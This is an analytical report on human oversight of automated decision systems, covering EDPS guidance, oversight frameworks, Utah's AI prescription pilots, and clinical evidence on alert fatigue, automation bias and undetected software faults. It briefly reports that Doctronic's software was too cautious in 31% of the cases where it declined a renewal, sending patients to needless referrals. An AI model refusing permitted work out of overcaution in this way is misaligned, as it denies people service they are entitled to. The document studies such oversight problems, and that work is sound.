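The EDPS also criticises sample checks, the main tool of the first view. Staff usually check a sample after the decisions have taken effect, and a person whose case isn't in the sample may never learn of an error. The EDPS still recommends sampling where there are too many decisions to review, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also suggests ways to keep overseers alert, such as software that inserts fictional threats into the images X-ray security screeners see. But it concludes that oversight alone can't fix a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates people's rights. It wants institutions to review systems before deployment and reject some of them, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

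The EDPS went further in May 2026, saying that a system has a design problem if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and that it shouldn't go into production until the risks "have been properly mitigated".

It didn't define "frequent". Staff at the Turkish hospital laboratory look at four tubes in five, which sounds frequent. But the software is designed to hold those tubes, and most of their results may be fine. A better measure is how often people have to change the system's answer. A low figure, though, may only mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, so someone should independently check a sample of the reviewed cases.

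### Testing, limiting and refusing

The sceptics' argument implies that a deployer should care more about testing the system before launch than about the stop button. Before turning on automatic release, the ferritin laboratory could run twenty stored samples with known values between 3 and 30. The software would pass all twenty as normal, and somebody would find the typing error that afternoon. With only a stop button, the laboratory would have to wait until someone noticed the fault.

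A stop button is also poorly suited to a system that was bad from the start. Staff tend to press it when something changes, such as when complaints suddenly rise. If software has wrongly refused one expense claim in twenty since its first day, no day looks unusual. By the time anyone measures the error rate, the people who used to handle claims may have moved to other jobs. Before launch they are still there, so an organisation that refuses to deploy the system loses only the savings it had hoped for.

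Limiting the system's scope can prevent more errors than reviewing its output. Suppose the software handles 2,000 claims a month. It gets 0.5% of the 1,800 claims with printed receipts wrong (9 errors) and 20% of the 200 with handwritten receipts (40 errors). A reviewer who looks at all 2,000 decisions and catches half of the errors removes about 25. If staff handle the claims with handwritten receipts instead, the software makes 40 fewer errors and still handles 90% of the claims. The staff will make some mistakes, but they have 200 claims to read instead of 2,000.

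To find this out, the deployer has to test each type of case separately and decide beforehand what error rate is acceptable. Otherwise a manager who has already paid for the software will be tempted to accept whatever rate the test produces.

The stop button is still necessary, because somebody could mistype the ferritin limit the day after the laboratory passes its test, and a model that worked well last year may do worse on this year's cases. Green wants monitoring after launch too. The sceptics object to using a stop button as a reason to approve a doubtful system.

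### The reply: specify the oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of this. They cite Green's warning that oversight can create an illusion of control, and agree that oversight is sometimes infeasible. But they think it can work if an organisation designs it properly by specifying who watches for what, how these overseers judge the risk, when they act and what they can do.

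The framework has three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can change or retrain the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene.

One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Such software can mark a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed. Suppose it does, and the radiologist compares the mark with the image and the patient's earlier scans and sees that it is wrong (monitoring). Acting on the mark could lead to unnecessary treatment (assessing the risk), so the radiologist overrides the software (deciding), then corrects the report and records the discrepancy (intervening).

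Many organisations would take no further action. In the framework, the record also goes to the systemic layer, where clinical safety officers review performance figures every week or month. If false alarms cluster, the officers work out whether this is chance or a real decline in performance, and how many patients it could affect. A governance committee can then limit the software to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and reports the problem to the vendor. If the software no longer performs as certified, regulators in the compliance layer can require retraining or withdraw approval.

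This answers part of the sceptics' case, because correcting one scan can now lead to correcting the system. Writing everything down can also expose gaps. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for an automated hiring system, they noticed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other.

The decision step is the weakest. The template asks for decision rules, but the CT example leaves most decisions to the radiologist's judgement and doesn't specify how many false alarms would require the committee to act. A laboratory could set a more definite rule. For example, if two random checks in one week find a wrong result, the senior scientist suspends that test the same day.

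There is also no evidence yet that the framework reduces harm, which is Gaube and colleagues' criterion for effective oversight. They applied the template to four fields and found that it helped them think through responsibilities, but they didn't measure outcomes. They also leave open what an organisation should do when effective oversight isn't possible. The sceptics would say it shouldn't use the system.

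### Systems that nobody reviews case by case

Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from arrangements in which a person sees an algorithm's output and decides whether to follow it, as in the CT example, where a radiologist looks at every scan. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the usual models of a human in, on or over the loop also assume that a person receives the output. The finding that judges misuse risk scores is therefore weak evidence about whether a laboratory manager will suspend a faulty test.

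Gaube and colleagues' example of automated insulin delivery is closer. A pump adjusts a diabetic person's background insulin by itself, often while the person is asleep, so nobody approves each change. Alarms warn of dangerous blood sugar levels, and the user can suspend the pump at any time. Clinicians review the records about every three months and adjust the settings. The stakes are high, but the user can detect a faulty sensor without relying on it, through a finger-prick test or symptoms such as shakiness. The ferritin patients have only their tiredness, and a "normal" result seems to give them a reason to dismiss it.

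The sceptics' evidence does apply to the parts of low-stakes oversight where people review individual cases, such as escalations, appeals and sample checks. For example, the German tax officials examined randomly selected returns no more thoroughly than flagged ones.

Inattentive checkers do less damage in a sample check than in case-by-case review, though. If the ferritin laboratory's checker notices only half of the errors, four random checks a day have a 64% chance of finding the fault within ten days, down from 87%, and doubling the number of checks brings the chance back to 87%. Catching one error is enough to correct the limit for everyone, whereas a reviewer who approves each result has to catch every error separately.

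This works only if the checkers miss errors independently, and they won't if they all rely on the software's mistaken limit. Having them judge each result before they see the software's answer would help.

The criticism that oversight makes poor systems look acceptable doesn't depend on how well reviewers perform, so it applies fully to low-stakes systems. A manager who sees a stop button and a sampling plan may approve software that would otherwise seem too risky. An organisation can guard against this by asking whether it would still launch the system if nobody could intervene for the first month. If it wouldn't, either the system needs more work or the decision isn't low-stakes.

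## When a decision counts as low-stakes

All four views allow lighter oversight when less is at stake. Classifying a decision as low-stakes therefore largely determines how closely people will watch the system, and the deployer often does the classifying itself. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) warn in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk wherever an assessment leaves room for discretion. Risk and compliance staff they talked to gave the same impression.

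### How governments draw the line

Singapore's method is the simplest. *Annex C*, published by IMDA, the country's regulator for information technology and media, places a decision on a grid by severity and probability of harm. Its example is an online shop that uses AI to recommend food. A bad recommendation does little harm because customers decide for themselves whether to buy, so the shop doesn't need a human in the loop. IMDA reaches the same answer whether bad recommendations are frequent or rare, so only the severity of harm from a single recommendation matters in this example.

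Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, to give each automated decision system a percentage score that places it at one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete this assessment and publish the results before putting a system into production, and to update them when the system's function or scope changes. The questions cover effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. Older wording from the Secretariat describes the least serious decisions as "reversible and brief" and the most serious as "irreversible and perpetual".

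In Canada, an automated system at level 1 or 2 may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review at levels 2 to 4 but not at level 1. A department that wrongly scores its own system at level 1 can therefore avoid review by experts who might have noticed the error, although outsiders can still read the published assessment.

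The EU's AI Act classifies systems by use. Its high-risk uses include marking exams, screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. A system with a listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Act's original timetable applied these duties from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Deployers should check which date now applies.

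Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The Act probably doesn't cover the ferritin laboratory's software at all, because software that only follows rules written by people isn't AI under the Act's definition.

Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Dinstein and Kim also classify decisions by subject, asking whether a decision has financial, legal or health consequences. They think a chatbot that tells customers where to find a form needs only periodic checks, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person in the loop. This test is easy to apply, but it puts a €3 reimbursement in the same category as a €30,000 one.

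### Many small errors

Suppose a toll bridge uses cameras to read number plates. Its software decides a million times a month whether a driver has paid, and charges a €20 penalty whenever it finds no payment. A single wrong penalty looks low-stakes because the sum is small and the company can refund it, but if 0.5% of the decisions are wrong in this way, drivers lose €100,000 a month through 5,000 wrong penalties.

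A scoring scheme can easily miss this total. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) tells teams to score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. Any likelihood below 5% scores 1. If the bridge's team scores the risk of a single wrong decision, the result is 1 × 1 = 1. If the team scores the risk that the software will charge thousands of wrong penalties this month, the likelihood scores 5. A loss of €100,000 might score 3 for impact, which makes 15. The team should score a month of the system's output as well as a single decision.

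The larger total justifies spending more on checking the system as a whole, but not reviewing every crossing. At €4 a review, that would cost €4 million a month to prevent at most €100,000 of losses. Checking 1,000 random crossings a month would cost €4,000 and have a 63% chance of finding at least one case of a fault that affects one crossing in a thousand. Fixing that fault would save drivers €20,000 a month.

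### Errors that fall on the same people

Now suppose the cameras confuse two letters, and all 5,000 wrong penalties go to the same 500 commuters. The error rate and the total loss are the same as before, but each commuter now has ten penalties a month to dispute and loses €200, which can leave someone short of rent.

An ordinary sample check would probably miss the pattern. A sample of 1,000 crossings would contain about five errors whether the errors fell on 5,000 drivers or on 500. Even with 500, there would be only about a 2% chance that two of the five belonged to the same driver. When checkers find an error, they should therefore look up that driver's other crossings, which would reveal nine more wrong penalties if the errors fell on 500 drivers.

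IMDA raises a similar problem with its food shop, which might keep recommending sugary drinks to customers with a particular profile. One recommendation does almost no harm, but hundreds to the same person might be harmful, so IMDA suggests that the shop review its assessment regularly and adjust the system if necessary. Canada's questionnaire covers effects on communities, which helps if someone can name the community in advance, but few people would think to ask about drivers with a particular letter on their number plates.

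### Errors that take time to undo

A deployer that calls a decision reversible should check that it can undo the harm as well as the decision. The bridge operator can refund a penalty in full. The ferritin laboratory can correct a result in seconds, but it can't restore the several months of good health that the patient lost.

The harm from an error may also grow until someone notices it. An error that costs a person €20 a month adds up to €20 if staff find it after one month and €240 if they take a year. The stakes then depend partly on the level of oversight, which the deployer was supposed to choose based on the stakes. To avoid this circularity, the deployer can assume that an error will go unnoticed for a year and ask whether the harm would still be small. It can also make the decision expire sooner, so that an error can't last as long.

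### Approvals and refusals

The company loses a toll if the bridge's software clears a driver who hasn't paid, but a driver wrongly penalised for not paying loses €20. The company chose the software and can spread its losses over a million crossings, so it seems fair to let the software clear drivers by itself but have a person check the penalties.

This is also much cheaper than checking everything. Suppose the software proposes 20,000 penalties a month, 5,000 of them wrong. Reviewing all 20,000 would cost €80,000. It would save drivers €100,000 if the reviewers caught every mistake, but if they caught only half, the review would cost more than it saved. Because the company pays for the review and drivers pay for the errors, a company that considers only its own costs may review too little even when its reviewers are good.

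Some laws treat refusals more strictly than approvals. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that judgement. Including delays makes sense because an insurer could otherwise approve easy requests in seconds and leave everyone else waiting indefinitely.

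Wrongly approving a request isn't always safer than wrongly denying it, though. An insurer that wrongly approves a scan mostly loses money, but software that wrongly renews a blood thinner may cause the patient to bleed. Wrongly withholding the drug may cause a stroke. Since either error may harm the patient, automating only the approvals doesn't make this decision low-stakes.

### Utah's dispute over prescription renewals

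Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company to let it test a product, if the responsible regulator agrees. The office's first medical pilot lets software from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, reports that the pilot launched in January 2026.

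Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their medicine. The software looks for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. Once the pilot has passed its first stage, the software can send renewals that fit the guidelines straight to a pharmacy. A physician decides cases that are complicated or raise a safety concern.

The software therefore mainly automates approvals. It also automatically refuses people if it can't confirm who they are or read the label, and gives them an email address for technical support. The agreement does entitle patients to ask for a physician at any point, though.

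Doctronic's proposal described routine refills as "a lower risk patient encounter". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagreed in an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. These harms come from wrong approvals, and patients may not complain because they got the medicine they asked for.

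Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the answer may depend on what the software is compared with. It could be worse than a careful reassessment but better than a busy doctor who renews a prescription without asking any questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record and considers how much information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription.

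The agreement reduces the stakes by limiting what the software can do. It may renew only medicines on a list of about 190, none of them controlled substances. It can't change a dose, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, which partly answers the board's worry about years of unsuitable treatment. But the list includes two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a single bad decision about either could do serious harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the state has since removed two other drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

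### Making a new prescription low-stakes

A newer pilot shows how much a deployer can reduce the stakes by limiting what the software can do. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne to adults in Utah. A first prescription is normally riskier than a renewal because no clinician has chosen the treatment.

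Nolla's software can prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe any oral medicine, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. It must choose from treatment plans approved in advance.

A mistake could still irritate someone's skin or waste several weeks treating a rash that isn't acne, but the patient can usually stop using the cream. The limit on oral medicines works even if the software makes an error with high confidence, because isotretinoin isn't among its options. The exclusions protect patients less when they depend on patients' answers, since someone may not know that she is pregnant.

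Physicians also check the software's early decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets similar stages for Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renew some psychiatric medicines | Issue first prescriptions for acne |
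| Physicians approve before release | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | A second stage of 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

Each group of medicines in Doctronic's first stage must now qualify separately for automatic release, and the state must approve the move. This is a clear improvement. With about 190 medicines on the list, 250 patients would average little more than one renewal per medicine, and common medicines would probably make up most of the renewals. Physicians could have approved 250 easy renewals and learned almost nothing about how the system handles blood thinners.

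Published accounts of the stages don't always match. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in its second stage, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that stage. For pilots like Nolla's, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes stricter terms than ASCO AI in Oncology does. Under the Office's terms, two physicians must independently approve each early prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if physicians agreed with the software at least 95% of the time and the software missed no exclusions. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and send every case back to physicians.

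Legion's targets are higher, at over 98% agreement in the first stage and over 99% in the second. Doctronic's 2025 agreement lists agreement with physicians as a measure but doesn't set a pass mark.

Even a perfect record in these stages would leave some uncertainty. If physicians found no serious errors in Nolla's first 100 patients, they could rule out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. After another 500 patients without a serious error, they could rule out rates above about 0.5%. That limit may be low enough for a mild skin cream, but it wouldn't be for a blood thinner.

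### What the liability terms change

The state has relaxed its licensing rules for these companies, but patients can still sue. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from excluding liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its user terms. Companies must also have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money, and every prescription carries a licensed physician's name.

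In Doctronic's case, however, the state agreed not to take certain disciplinary action against physicians who only let their names be used on the software's renewals and have no contact with the patient. It is also unclear how much responsibility the company has. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts haven't settled this, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

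Federal law is a further complication because Utah can't waive it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval.

A right to sue is much more valuable to a patient who ends up in hospital than to someone who buys the wrong $20 cream, because a lawsuit over the cream would cost far more than the cream. A deployer therefore shouldn't count on liability to expose small errors, even if there are thousands of them.

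### The first results

Fierce Healthcare reports that in Doctronic's first five months of results, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the rest, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Physicians thought the software had been too cautious in 31% of the cases where it didn't recommend renewal.

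That is about 22 recommended renewals that neither physician accepted and about 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 requests. The renewals matter more if the medicine could harm the patient, while the referrals mostly waste time. A single agreement rate would not distinguish between these errors. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, said the company can tune the software to approve more. That would reduce unnecessary referrals but could also produce more wrong approvals, so someone should measure both error rates again after any such change.

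The 97% figure is also rather generous, because it requires only one physician's acceptance. Suppose each physician would independently accept one in ten unsuitable renewals. Then 19% would get through if either physician could approve them, compared with 1% if both had to, as the state's terms require for pilots like Nolla's.

Doctronic's own physicians did the review, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". But physicians were still authorising every prescription, so the results couldn't show what happens when the software acts alone. The state also had no robust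 evidence yet that the pilot benefited patients.

### What evidence would settle the question

For prescriptions, the most useful evidence would come from randomly assigning eligible patients to the software or to their usual clinic, then counting serious side effects, hospital visits and missed doses over the following year. This would test the board's claim that patients need a reassessment, and Doctronic's claim that easier renewals help people keep taking their medicine.

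Such a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the software had doubled the rate of serious harm from one patient in 1,000 to two. The pilots' early stages, with a few hundred to just over a thousand patients, can reveal common mistakes, but the state would have to follow patients' records for much longer to find rare harms. Until it has done so, it has a stronger case for automating prescriptions for acne creams than for blood thinners.

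The toll bridge company could find out at much lower cost whether its penalty decisions are low-stakes. If it checked 1,000 random crossings each month for a year, it would find about 60 wrong penalties. It could then use each driver's full record to see how much the driver lost in total and how long the refund took. Someone outside the team that runs the software should do this, because that team has an incentive to underestimate risk. The decision is low-stakes if the worst-affected drivers lost €40 and got it back within a week, but not if some lost €2,400 over the year, even though the software was right 99.5% of the time.

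## Whether people catch the system's mistakes: evidence from clinical decision support

A sample check or an escalation prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the mistake. Medicine has the longest record on whether people notice mistakes, because hospital software has been warning doctors about their prescriptions for more than 25 years. Doctors still make every decision, but the record covers both mistakes a reviewer can make: dismissing a correct warning and accepting wrong advice.

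### How doctors override a warning

Some drugs, such as haloperidol and methadone, lengthen the QT interval, a measure of how long the heart takes to contract and recover with each beat. A very long interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes hospital software that checks a patient's earlier heart tracings when a doctor orders one of these drugs. If the interval was 500 milliseconds or more, a warning window interrupts the order until the doctor responds. The doctor can remove the order, cancel the warning, acknowledge or override it, or accept it without taking any action.

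The study counts a doctor as complying with the warning only if they remove the order. A doctor who responds to the warning by keeping the drug but ordering extra ECGs would count as having ignored it.

Some systems have doctors select a reason when they override a warning, which helps a little. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 warnings about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason, chosen 283 times, was that they would repeat the measurement. That is sensible if the first reading was unreliable, but also an easy option for a doctor who just wants to close the window. To tell the two apart, someone would have to check whether the doctor took a second reading.

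### Justified and unjustified overrides

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians examined patients' records to judge whether the overrides were justified. For warnings that two drugs might interact, the share of overrides judged justified ranged from 0% to 84% across the studies in the review's table. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed, so the range probably reflects differences in the warnings and in what counted as a good reason in each study. All five studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug effects after unjustified overrides.

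A high override rate doesn't show that doctors are careless. The table compares three studies: *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals; *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*; and *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, from a large teaching hospital.

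| Warnings | Share that doctors overrode | What reviewers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions in primary care, 2009–2011 | 60% of 24,849 | 68% of 496 sampled overrides were justified |
| Drugs that may be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys, over three years | 78% of 4,120 | 29% of 289 sampled overrides were justified |
| Very severe drug interactions in a teaching hospital, 2019–2021 | 88% of 38,409 | Pharmacists recommended a change in 3% of the overrides they reviewed |

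The teaching hospital had the highest override rate, but its overrides were apparently the least concerning. A single combination of blood thinners set off half of its warnings, and the software didn't account enough for individual patients. In the kidney study, doctors overrode a smaller share of warnings, but most of those overrides were mistakes.

In the primary care study, about a third of the sampled overrides were unjustified. Some exposed patients to heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. If that share held for all the overrides, doctors would have wrongly dismissed about 19 of every 100 warnings. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers sampled only the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode the most.

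### Alert fatigue

People who see many unimportant warnings start paying less attention to all of them, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding warnings can become a habit, so that doctors also dismiss those that could have prevented harm.

The kidney study is consistent with fatigue. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer kidney warnings in three years overrode 70% of them on average, while the 40 who received more overrode 90.5%. But the second group may have had more patients who had taken the same drug safely for years, so fatigue may not explain the whole difference.

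*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examines the sources of unimportant warnings at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group whose software interrupted staff about 3.7 million times in the first half of 2023. Excluding drug interaction and allergy warnings, 11 of roughly 1,500 types of alert accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

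The most frequent alert was a reminder to verify the medicines a patient took at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. Pharmacists and physicians share the task, and the alert appeared whenever a physician opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. Diagnoses such as depression in a patient's history triggered it, even if the patient had come in for something else. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time. A nurse who has dismissed it for dozens of patients with broken bones could easily dismiss it for someone who is suicidal.

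Four of the eight most persistent alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements. This is a problem for efforts to improve oversight by requiring more warnings, because each added warning makes staff a little less likely to read the others.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

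Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. Accuracy fell in both groups even though all the radiologists could see the images themselves.

The newer trials use advice from current AI models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for a randomly chosen half of the physicians and, for the other half, inserted errors into the recommendations for three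 of the six cases.

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given correct advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with correct advice and 76.1% in the group with some wrong advice.

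The average covers all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the altered cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

Some of the gap may come from the comparison group's advantage rather than from automation bias, though, because that group received good advice instead of no advice. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

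Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied an AI system's naturally occurring errors. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from taking a second look at the questions.

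Physicians who were right kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the system contradicted them. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because a physician who is already confident is more likely to judge a source irrelevant.

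By the paper's counts, the system's own answers were right about 87.5% of the time, so physicians with its help did worse than the system alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes earlier trials in which physicians using GPT-4 didn't automatically outperform the model either. In such cases, a reviewer who can override the system can make its decisions less accurate, which is part of Green's argument against relying on human oversight. But Chanda and colleagues took their questions from existing test sets, and a real patient can tell a doctor things that the software never receives.

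Two randomised trials had more encouraging results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read lung samples both with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted 12 cases in which a pathologist became less accurate by adopting its error. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists identified most of the model's invented details and made fewer errors overall when working with it. The cardiologists reported clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of responses, but that figure could leave out inventions that sounded right to them.

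The kind of error may explain part of the difference. Researchers who plant an error usually want one that a good doctor could catch. A model's own errors may come in cases that are hard for everyone, where the doctor would have been wrong anyway, so agreeing with the model doesn't lower the doctor's accuracy. People's trust in the software also matters, and Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up that trust. The trials show that wrong advice can mislead even experienced and trained people, but they don't give a single detection rate that a deployer could use for its own staff.

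### Faults that leave the screen empty

Alert fatigue and automation bias are both responses to something the system displays. If a warning fails to appear, the doctor has nothing to accept or override and no reason to think anything is missing. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two that produced too few alerts and two that produced too many.

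| Fault | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The software's code for the drug amiodarone changed, but the alert still looked for the old code | 9,774 missing alerts in just over three years | The alert failed during a demonstration |
| Someone apparently edited a reminder about lead tests by accident | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days | The researchers drew graphs of all 201 active alerts |
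| A software upgrade changed how reminders worked | 859,182 extra alerts within days | Many users reported it immediately |
| A service that classifies drugs failed after a restart | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days | Users began reporting it almost immediately |

(According to the paper's methods section, however, a review of alert counts found the last three.) The numbers overstate how many patients each fault affected, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

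Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms but can damage the thyroid. The hospital's software reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year without a recent test. In November 2009 the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the reminder. The fault had no visible effect for the first year, because patients already taking the drug kept the old code and new patients weren't due a reminder yet. After that, reminders declined slowly as old patients were replaced by new ones, whose code the reminder didn't recognize.

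In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the software with this reminder as an example, and it didn't appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff fixed the fault the next day. It had lasted more than three years, during which the software still produced about 70% of the expected reminders and no doctor saw a screen that looked obviously wrong.

The discovery prompted the team to graph every other alert. The reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stood out because it had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar reminders for children of other ages had continued. Someone had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status without filling in any values, so no child could meet them. Someone later removed them. Neither change was in the log that staff kept by hand, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old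 backup tapes to find out what had happened. A hospital that wanted to go back and find the children who missed a test would have faced the same problem.

Faults that produced obviously wrong suggestions were far less likely to last. After the upgrade, the software suggested a mammogram and cholesterol screening for a healthy two-month-old boy, an error any doctor would notice.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 people in charge of clinical software at American healthcare organisations. The sample wasn't representative, but 27 of the 29 had experienced at least one malfunction. Faults had come to light through users' reports at 24 of the organisations, through routine testing at nine and through reviews of performance reports at six. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar faults recurring across organisations and types of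 software. According to a summary of that work by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, most of these also came to light through users. Because users mainly report what they can see, hospitals' lists of known faults probably leave out many that have no visible effect.

### Poland's job centres

The EDPS gives an example from outside medicine. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centre advisers could change the category that software gave an unemployed person. Workload, poor training and pressure from their organisations often kept them from using this power effectively, according to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

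Hospital doctors often override warnings, but the advisers found it hard to override the software. Much of the difference could be because busy people tend to choose whatever lets them get on with their work. A doctor can override a drug warning with one click, but following it means finding another drug. The advisers could accept the software's category by doing nothing, while changing it took time.

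Newer medical AI can put doctors in the Polish advisers' position. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a patient's thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while the software flags it as highly suspicious. The patient may have an unnecessary procedure if the doctor goes along with the software. A doctor who overrules it has to document the decision and reassure the patient, who could be harmed if the software was right.

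An organisation can make accepting and overriding the software's output more equal in effort. If it asks for a written reason for every override, it could also ask for one in a random tenth of the cases where staff agree with the software. It should also check how much extra time an override takes. If accepting a category takes ten seconds and changing it takes ten minutes, an adviser with one spare hour a day can change at most six of their 40 daily cases.

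### Fewer and better warnings

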